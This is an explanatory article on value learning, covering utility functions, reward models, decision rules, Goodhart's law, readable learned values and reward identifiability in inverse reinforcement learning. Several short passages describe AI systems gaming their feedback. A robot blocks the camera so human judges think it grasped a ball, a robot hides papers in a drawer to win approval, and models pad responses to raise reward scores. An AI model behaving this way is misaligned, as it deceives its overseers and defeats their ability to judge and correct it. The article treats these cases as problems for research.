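# Human-readable utility functions in value learning from feedback

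## Value learning, utility functions and decision rules

In value learning, an AI system uses evidence to estimate what people want, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Such a system, called a value learner, acts on its current estimate while it is still learning. In most formal accounts, the estimate is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A separate procedure, the decision rule, uses those numbers and the system's beliefs to choose an action. People can correct a mistaken estimate only if they can read it, which requires knowing what its numbers mean.

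### From written goals to learned ones

The direct way to give a machine a goal is for a programmer to choose a quantity for it to maximize. But programmers make mistakes, and Armstrong, in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), warns that mistakes in hand-coded values may have strongly negative consequences. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* also says that even small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results, but it gives a reason for optimism about learning values from data instead, which is that machine learning is good at using data to pick out the right hypothesis from a vast space of them.

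The term "value learner" goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. His target was reinforcement learning, the training method in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Such a system aims at reward, and people want other things. Dewey therefore defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, so long as their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. The designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and the probabilities shift as evidence comes in. The agent values an action $a$ by averaging over the pool:

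$$V(a) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, EU_U(a)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $EU_U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ if $U$ is the right utility function.

Suppose a hypothetical household robot has two candidate utility functions. Under the first, which has probability 0.7, the owner likes a tidy desk, and tidying is worth 10. Under the second, which has probability 0.3, the papers lie in an order that matters, and tidying is worth −40. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0 under both. Tidying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5, so the robot leaves the desk alone. If the owner's reactions later raise the first candidate's probability to 0.9, the expected utility of tidying becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, and the robot tidies.

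The robot always acts on an unfinished estimate. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes *ambitious* value learning as the attempt to learn a utility function good enough for an AI to pursue more capably than people could. The essay studies this aim assuming unlimited data and computing power, and it explicitly sets aside two practical problems that a working value learner has to handle: a system may use its utility function before learning has converged, and the function may stop being valid when circumstances change.

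### What the numbers in a utility function mean

Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 40 and 100 to three outcomes. If she always knows which outcome each option will produce, her choices depend only on the order of these numbers. Replacing them with 0, 90 and 100, or any other numbers in the same order, would leave her choices unchanged. Decision theorists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its values is meaningful.

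Gambles need more. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 40 and 100, an even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 50, which is better than a sure 40. Changing the 40 to 90 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the sure outcome is now better than the gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives an everyday example. The probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at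 4.4 compared with 4.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to give numbers like the 40 a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and someone adjusts the odds until she likes both equally. If that happens at a 75% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. By the same method, a value of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 means that a person would give up the middle outcome for at least a 40% chance of the best one, with the worst as the alternative. A value of 90 means that she would require at least a 90% chance, so the two values ought to lead to different choices.

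The end points of the scale, by contrast, can be chosen freely. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Doubling the original values and adding 10, for example, gives 10, 90 and 210. The gamble is now worth 110 and still beats the sure outcome. The middle outcome again has a utility of 90, but here 90 means what 40 meant on the original scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the entry on rivals to expected utility, compares this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

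Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when such a function exists. A person's preferences between gambles must satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
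- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected values rank gambles as she does, and it is unique up to scale and shift. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes the theorem as the designer's theoretical justification for representing preferences as a single number. According to the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, essentially none of the conditions hold when people give feedback to AI systems, because preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. A learned utility function is therefore a model of a person, and may be inaccurate in places.

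The freedom of scale also causes a problem that doesn't arise in the ordinary theory, which has a single decision-maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can agree on every gamble while one finds the options wonderful or dreadful and the other finds them all much the same, so utilities alone do not allow comparison between people. The same is true of the candidates in a value learner's pool. If we divide the second candidate's numbers by ten at the robot's first estimate, that candidate taken alone still leads to the same choices. In the average, however, tidying scores 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 instead of −5, so the robot tidies the desk. Somebody has to put the candidates on a common scale, and evidence about the choices each candidate leads to cannot determine that scale.

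### Reward models and pairwise comparisons

The counterpart of a utility function in machine learning is a reward function, which scores a system's actions or responses. A reward model is a reward function learned from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model in place of human judges to score a language model's responses during training.

The feedback usually consists of comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A neural network reads the same prompt and responses and gives each response a score, $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

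$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training uses this formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1 between the two scores, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if she picked the other. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. If a hundred people compare the same two answers and 73 pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.

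The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Statisticians often fix this constant by convention, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. With language models, the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 7 for a medical answer and 5 for a poem therefore does not show that the medical answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, and advises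 against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

Rescaling a utility function is harmless, but rescaling these scores changes the predictions. Doubling them turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted 73% to 88%. The scale depends on how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which is different from how important the choice is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, so the gap is large even though little is at stake. If a question divides people evenly, the gap is near zero even when the question is important.

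The fitted scores can also put the options in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case with three options that people compare equally often. For example, A might beat B in 52.5% of comparisons and C in 52.5%, while B beats C in 62%. One would expect A to rank first because it beats both other options, but the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. A single number per option cannot reproduce all three results, so the fit is a compromise, and B's wide margin over C pulls its score above A's. Anyone who read the scores as a ranking would wrongly conclude that people prefer B to A.

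### Decision rules and unknown odds

Choosing between options on the basis of their utilities requires a decision rule. Expected-utility maximisation weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the largest total. In the example above, it picks the even gamble, with an expected utility of 50, over the sure 40. Maximin, the worst-case rule, finds each option's lowest expected utility across a set of hypotheses and picks the option with the highest minimum. If the gamble's odds could be anything, its minimum is 0, so maximin picks the sure 40.

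The case for a rule like maximin rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player faces risk because she knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Someone who cannot put defensible odds on what will happen faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people considering a bet on a tennis match. One knows that the players are evenly matched, the other has never heard of either, and both give each player a probability of one half. It still seems reasonable for the first to bet and for the second to stay out.

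Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above. One way to explain these choices is to suppose that the person has a *set* of probability distributions, called a credal set, and treats all of them as possible. Maximin over that set reproduces both choices, because red wins one third of the time while black might never win, and "black or yellow" wins two thirds of the time while "red or yellow" might win only one third.

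A value learner may assign a candidate utility function a probability of one half because thousands of comparisons support that figure, or because it has almost no feedback and its designers had to choose some prior. Dewey's average gives the function the same weight in both cases.

### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone starts aiming at it. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that longer responses tend to get higher scores from reward models because they are more likely to contain something the rater wanted. Length is some evidence of quality when nobody wrote the answers with the score in mind, but it stops being evidence once a language model is trained against the score and can raise it by padding.

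Learning the goal from data does not obviously protect it from Goodhart's law. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that designers must still specify by hand who "the human" is and how to deal with that human's inconsistencies, and that these choices are as open to Goodhart's law as a written goal. The essay's author largely agrees.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85,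 all of it error. With a hundred such options it will average about 2.5, so searching through more options increases the expected disappointment.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. If the true values vary about as much as the errors do, the correction should halve each estimate's distance from the average. This requires knowing roughly how large the errors are, and if the same people made the same mistake throughout the feedback, the feedback alone may not reveal it.

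## Why people need to read the learned values

The requirement that people should be able to read what a value learner has learned appears in a short exchange on the online forum LessWrong. The exchange began on 11 May 2023, when Roger Dearnaley asked, "Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning?" Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. LessWrong's index of posts on the theory, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists the question.

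In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that an infra-Bayesian agent makes decisions by applying maximin to a credal set, as if an adversary, which infra-Bayesians call Murphy, were choosing the distribution. Dearnaley wanted to know whether such an agent would treat human values as another unknown part of its environment, and so assume the worst about them that the evidence still allowed.

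One respondent thought the theory useful for showing what agents can achieve when none of their hypotheses is exactly right, but had doubts about using it in practice. The utility numbers in such an agent "don't have to make sense to humans", which the respondent saw as an obstacle to any method in which people reflect on what the AI is learning and use their conclusions to steer it. The respondent considered that kind of feedback important.

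Dearnaley disagreed, arguing that a value learner should end up ranking both outcomes and gambles as people do. Its utility function would then match theirs up to scale and shift, so once the learner has made good progress, this function "ought to make a lot of sense to us". The respondent asked whether this was a desired property or a guaranteed one, and pointed out that the utility function behind a given good policy depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent uses some worst-case reasoning, the function that produces good behaviour may look strange to people.

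Even for an agent that maximises expected utility, Dearnaley's argument applies only when the agent has almost finished learning. People have most reason to read its estimate earlier, when it still contains mistakes.

### Four premises

The case for readable values depends on four premises:

- Feedback leaves the utility function underdetermined, meaning that several different functions fit the feedback equally well.
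- Some errors in the learned function do not show in behaviour until the system is in a new situation.
- People can correct an error in the learned values only if the values are in a form that they understand.
- A correction changes the system's behaviour in the way that the person making it expects.

The household robot, for which tidying the desk is worth 10 if the owner likes a tidy desk and −40 if the order of her papers matters, shows how the first two work together. Suppose the designers give the tidy-desk candidate a probability of 0.9 at the start, and the robot spends its first month in the living room, where nothing on the tables lies in any particular order. Both candidates recommend tidying there. If the owner approves with the same probability $q$ under each of them, her approval teaches the robot nothing about which is right:

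$$P(\text{tidy desk} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.1\,q} = 0.9$$

After a month without a complaint, the robot enters the study. Tidying the desk still looks worthwhile at a probability of 0.9, so the robot stacks the papers.

Better feedback may not be enough to solve the problem. One afternoon in the study would have taught the robot which candidate was right, but the designers would have had to know that the candidates differed there. Formal results also show that some ambiguity remains even after unlimited observation of a person's behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that AI systems should learn a reward function from a user and then train on it. They assumed that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They found this plausible because most people learn what others want, and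 because machine learning handles vague concepts well when it has enough examples. But they also listed poor performance on inputs unlike the training data as a relevant weakness of current methods.

An error can also stay hidden while a system's surroundings stay the same. In the Atari game Breakout, a player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the bricks further back are worth more points. An AI system that maximises the score will therefore aim for those bricks first, even if people would rather finish the round sooner. This difference does no harm because the game offers no way to do anything terrible for points. A robot that can move freely around a house can do many more things, some of which could be harmful.

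Dearnaley answers this in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI value learner*, which he published two weeks after his question. He argues that any AI able to do scientific research must be able to tell where its models stop being valid, including its model of what people want. A value learner with this ability would be cautious in situations its model does not cover, and it would have a strong incentive to study human preferences further, since knowing them better helps it satisfy them. On this view, the learner would find most of its errors before people did.

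But the learner first has to recognise that a situation is new. The robot may see the desk as just another table with paper on it. If its model of the owner is wrong, it may also misread her reaction. When she finds the stack and swears, the robot might conclude that it left the desk too messy. Dearnaley also expects alignment experts, regulators and politicians to want to inspect the part of the system that estimates human utility. He thinks human researchers must first build a learner good enough to improve itself in the right direction. If he is right, people might need to read the values less as the learner improves, but they would still need to read them at the beginning.

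People seem able to correct things they do not understand. A dog owner corrects a dog without reading its mind, and developers correct reward models by adding comparisons without knowing what any part of the network does. These corrections change behaviour, but the person making them cannot tell whether she has removed the cause of the error or only one of its effects. According to Leike and colleagues, if we understood the reward function, we would know what the agent is optimising for, and so whether its aims match the user's.

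Putting the learned values into a form people can understand may itself be difficult. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner writes that what an AI has learned gets harder to explain as its picture of the world becomes more complicated. A good explanation also depends on what people want explained and how, so a tool for explaining the AI has to learn something about human preferences before it can report them. Steiner concludes that explaining such a system involves many of the same problems as value learning.

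Finally, the owner's correction has to do what she expects. Suppose she sees that the robot gives the tidy-desk candidate a probability of 0.9 and lowers it to 0.85, expecting the robot to leave her papers alone. Tidying now has an expected utility of 8.5 − 6 = 2.5, so the robot still stacks them. She would have to go below 0.8 to change its choice. If the robot used maximin over the two candidates, it would leave the desk alone whatever the probabilities, because tidying could be worth −40. An owner who did want a tidy desk would then have to delete the other candidate, since raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would have no effect.

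A designer could reduce this problem by showing the owner each value alongside the choices it leads to. The owner could then adjust the value until the choices looked right. This works for a desk, but a system that acts in many settings makes far more choices than anyone could look through. The learning process can also undo a correction. If the robot treats the owner's edit as one more piece of evidence, a thousand later approvals may outweigh it, but if it treats the edit as final, her mistakes become permanent.

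### Errors that different kinds of feedback can catch

Leike and colleagues list several ways people can tell a value learner what they want, including demonstrations, scores, preferences between two stretches of behaviour and explicit statements of an objective. For the owner of the household robot, the practical options are to judge what the robot does, compare possible outcomes or edit a written statement of its values.

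A person who judges a robot's behaviour can catch any mistake she sees, but unless the robot proposes its actions in advance, she sees the mistake only after it has happened. Suppose the robot stacks her papers and loses their order, and she presses a button to show disapproval. Her disapproval doesn't identify the cause. The robot may have given no weight to the order of the papers, which is an error in its values, or it may have failed to notice that they were in any order, which is an error in its beliefs. According to Leike and colleagues, one advantage of learning the reward function separately is that developers can tell a fault in the reward model from a fault in the behaviour trained on it.

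Mistakes she does not see are a greater problem. A robot that sweeps all the papers into a drawer leaves a clean desk and may earn her approval. Steiner recalls a real experiment in which people judged a robot's behaviour to train it to pick up a ball. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, and the people watching thought it had succeeded. He thinks expensive, careful supervision works well as long as people understand what the AI is doing, and fails dramatically when they do not.

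Comparing outcomes lets the owner catch some errors before they do damage. The robot shows her two pictures of the study, one with the papers in a neat stack and one with the papers as she left them, and she picks the second. She doesn't need to know how to tidy a room or program a robot. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a bare answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

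However, somebody must think of showing her those two pictures. Her choice also has several possible explanations. She may care about the order of the papers, dislike having the robot in her study, or like a desk that looks used. What the robot should do with the recipes on the kitchen table depends on which explanation is right. More comparisons could distinguish between them if the robot or its designers have thought of the alternatives.

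People who can read and edit the learned values can correct an error before it affects any action, even if nobody has thought to ask about it. For example, the robot's owner reads that tidy surfaces are worth 10 and that the order of papers probably does not matter, and she corrects the second statement before the robot has entered the study. She can also notice that her plants are missing and add them, even though no earlier feedback mentioned them.

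The owner cannot easily tell from the statement how a capable system will act on it. "Clear surfaces are worth 10" looks harmless, but the robot might clear them by emptying everything into a drawer. According to Steiner, in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people were wrong about what behaviour their chosen measure would produce. People can make the same mistake when reading a goal as when writing one, so the owner still needs to look at what the robot does. The statement must also be the one that the robot acts on. If it only summarises a neural network that makes the decisions, her edits may change the summary without changing the decisions.

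### Meta-preferences

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays that ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner gives a further reason for involving people in the learning process. In the usual account of Goodhart's law in value learning, people have one set of true values. The AI learns something close to them, optimises it, and drives the world into states where the learned and true values diverge. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart and rejects the assumption that people have one set of true values. Human beings are physical systems, and even complete knowledge of someone's brain would leave room for different conclusions about what that person wants. To infer a person's preferences, an AI has to choose a model that separates their wants from their beliefs, habits and mistakes.

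For example, a robot's owner might resolve every January to keep her desk clear, only for papers to cover it again by February. In one model of her, she wants a clear desk but lacks the discipline to keep it that way. In another, she works best among her papers and makes the resolution because she feels she ought to. Both models can fit everything she has ever done. The robot should clear the desk if it uses the first model and leave it alone if it uses the second, and watching her for another year would not settle which model is right.

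A person may well have an opinion about which model of her a robot should use. She might want it to hold her to her resolutions, or she might be insulted if it treated her habits as weakness. These are meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how others should model or weigh one's own preferences. Steiner argues that an AI should choose its model of people by learning how they want to be modelled, and that people may want to be modelled a certain way without having any deep justification for it.

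In place of Absolute Goodhart, he proposes a picture called Relative Goodhart, in which one can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. Several kinds of behaviour are still bad in this picture:

- The AI may use a model of people that they would object to.
- It may settle conflicts between different models in a way that they dislike.
- It may push the world into a state where describing people in terms of preferences no longer works at all.

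An AI needs some model of the owner to learn how she wants to be modelled. Steiner acknowledges this circularity and considers it acceptable. The designers' first model therefore has some influence on everything that follows, which is a reason to let people see that model too.

Approval and disapproval convey little about such matters. If the owner objects when the robot clears her desk, the robot may conclude that she dislikes having it cleared on Tuesdays, and keep treating her as undisciplined. Steiner considers two possible outcomes of direct supervision. It might teach the AI to interpret feedback sensibly, which would reduce the need for meta-preferences, or the AI might never learn the kind of reasoning people want from it, even if the supervision otherwise works.

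This makes the requirement broader than the respondent's remark about utility numbers. An owner who reads "clear desk: 10" in a list of values can't tell whether the robot got this number from her resolutions or from her habits, so she would need to see the inference as well as the result. Some readable controls are also too limited for this. Steiner notes that most proposals for keeping an AI from having large effects on the world have settings that people can easily understand and change, but that no setting can turn one such method into a completely different one. His list of unsolved problems includes how to find out people's higher-order preferences and how to translate them into changes in the learning procedure.

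### The objection that people have no utility function

If people have no utility function, a value learner may seem to have nothing to get right or wrong. Steiner himself writes that there is no human utility function to put inside an AI, and the respondent in the exchange with Dearnaley also said that humans lack a unique one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values, and that a single utility scale does not allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards.

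The objection applies to the premise about underdetermined feedback, which assumes that one correct utility function exists and that the feedback merely fails to identify it. One can defend utility functions as a standard for good decisions without claiming that they describe people. Someone whose choice between two treatments changes with the wording of the leaflet usually regards this as a mistake, and a utility function could describe the choices she would make without such mistakes. But this defence requires a way to decide which of her inconsistencies are mistakes, and people disagree about that as well.

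People need to read the learned values even if there is no correct utility function. In that case, feedback leaves even more undetermined, because more data can't reveal a fact that doesn't exist. An error in the learned values is then something the person would reject if she understood it, and she can reject only what she can read. Her verdict is an imperfect test, since people may judge a hard moral question differently depending on which books they happened to read first. But if the AI never shows her its model of her, she can't make even this check. The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also requires something readable, because people can't negotiate standards they don't understand, although they would be reading a set of norms rather than a utility function.

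### Supervising actions without a utility function

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed act-based agents. An act-based agent predicts how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking about it, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It needs no utility function over outcomes, because the person's judgement of an action already takes its consequences into account. If the owner can reject "stack the papers on the desk" when the robot proposes it, she doesn't need to read the number a utility function assigns to the order of her papers. This conflicts with the premise that people can correct learned values only if the values are in a form they understand, since they only have to understand the proposed action.

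For many tasks, supervising a system's actions is probably enough. Leike and colleagues observe that a system that picks music has fewer ways to do damage than one that cleans a room. If someone dislikes a song, she skips it, and nobody needs an explicit description of her taste. People can supervise actions this way when the consequences appear quickly and are easy to reverse.

The household robot is a harder case because its owner cannot approve every movement of its arm. Leike and colleagues consider feedback on every interaction usually impractical, because a system might need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. An act-based robot would therefore act mostly on predicted ratings, and a month of the owner's approval in the living room could lead it to predict a high rating for stacking the papers in the study. The mistake would be in how it predicts her approval rather than in a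 utility function, and it would be no easier to see.

Some actions are also too difficult to judge one at a time. A beginner watching a grandmaster wants her to win but cannot tell whether a sacrifice is a good move or a blunder. Steiner similarly argues that people's ability to give informative feedback may be limited if they only evaluate the policies an AI proposes. A readable statement of what the AI is trying to achieve would at least let them check a plan's aim when they cannot follow its steps.

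## One behaviour fits many utility functions

The respondent's point to Dearnaley, that a utility function depends on how the agent makes decisions, also applies to people, and it limits what a value learner can find out by watching them. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation, and inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from a policy. The algorithm has to assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do, and the reward it infers depends on that assumption.

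### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between a person's reward function and her behaviour a planner. The planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, and it contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

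Suppose the household robot's owner always leaves her papers out on the desk. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Reward for papers left out | Reward for a clear desk | What a robot serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Leave the papers |
| She takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Clear the desk |
| She leaves papers out whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

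Mindermann and Armstrong show three ways to explain any policy. A rational planner fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. An anti-rational planner fits if we reverse the sign of that reward. An indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and always returns the same policy, fits with every reward, including a reward of zero everywhere, so any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

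Observing the owner more would not help, because the argument already assumes that the robot knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, since her answers are also behaviour, and the robot needs a planner to interpret them. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

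### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

The anti-rational owner seems absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule her out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
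2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three pairs in the table with very little extra code. The indifferent planner, for example, is just the policy with an instruction to ignore the reward.
3. These three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Given a sensible planner and reward, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

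They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the three in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to give the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account that one person finds sensible therefore also contains information about that person.

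Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. The negative result doesn't depend on it, because if the sensible pair were as simple as the others, it would only tie with them, and its sign-reversed version would still be about as simple. The four steps do depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language with a one-letter name for the sensible pair. They apply to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

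People still infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few of them will be enough for a value learner to infer the rest. One method they consider promising starts by assuming that a person is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic mistakes.

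Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is the right choice in both cases. If we could read Alice's reasoning as a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they represent, and even in a labelled program we would need to know that the labels were accurate.

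### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity remains even if we know the planner exactly. Suppose an agent always takes the action that leads to the highest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build on a transformation from 1999 called potential shaping. It takes a reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and replaces it with

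$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where the task ends.

For example, the robot has to travel from its dock through the hall to the study, where its task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The plain reward is 10 for entering the study and 0 for any other move. We can choose potentials of 20 for the dock, −10 for the hall and 0 for the study. The shaped reward for moving from the dock to the hall is then 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 20 = −29.

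| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | −2 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −29 |
| Hall to dock | 0 | 28 |
| Hall to study | 10 | 20 |

The best behaviour is the same in both columns, even though anyone reading the shaped column would think the robot should keep out of the hall and, if it ever ended up there, hurry back to its dock. Going from the dock to the study is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in plain rewards and −29 + 0.9 × 20 = −11 in shaped ones. Staying at the dock forever is worth 0 in plain rewards and −20 in shaped ones, so going to the study is better by 9 in both.

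This works because the potentials cancel. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. Over a whole journey, only the potential of the starting state is left, so every plan that begins at the dock loses the same 20.

### What each kind of data can distinguish

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards would remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds, assuming the learner correctly models how people produce the data. One such model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$. $Q(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. The table leaves out steps that can never happen, because their rewards can't be inferred from these kinds of data.

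| Data | Rewards that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | All rewards with the same best actions |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Rewards that differ by potential shaping, or by how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least all positive multiples of the true reward, and in some environments many others that keep the order |
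| Comparisons with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Only the true reward |

People who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't, because the frequency of their errors shows how much better one option is, while error-free comparisons show only which is better. This works only if the errors follow the formula exactly. The last row also requires people to compare stretches of any length, including an empty one, which fixes the zero point that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

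How a reward function divides reward among an action's results can matter a great deal. Suppose a robot carrying tea across a room spills it on one trip in ten, and not carrying the tea is worth 0. If a safe arrival is worth 10 and a spill −40, carrying the tea is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5 on average. It is also worth 5 if a safe arrival is worth 0 and a spill is worth 50, so no behaviour in this room can reveal which reward is right. If the owner then buys a thick carpet on which the robot spills half the time, carrying the tea is worth −15 under the sensible reward and 25 under the other. The owner would have had warning of this if she had read that the robot's reward for a spill was 50.

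Skalse and colleagues proved that if the odds of actions' outcomes change in enough situations, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a stronger result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showing that even a slight change in the odds of one action's outcomes allows the largest possible error. But they consider the ambiguity of Boltzmann-rational behaviour harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. Watching a person in several environments also narrows the possible rewards.

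### Slightly wrong models of people

In practice, the learner's model of people is always somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate studied which mistakes in this model still allow a reliable inference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the resulting error on a scale from 0, if the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders.

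Some of the learner's mistakes about how a person behaves do no harm. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner has the wrong $\beta$, it still recovers the right ranking of policies. Their longer 2024 paper shows that if we only need the best actions, the Boltzmann model also works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their errors follow.

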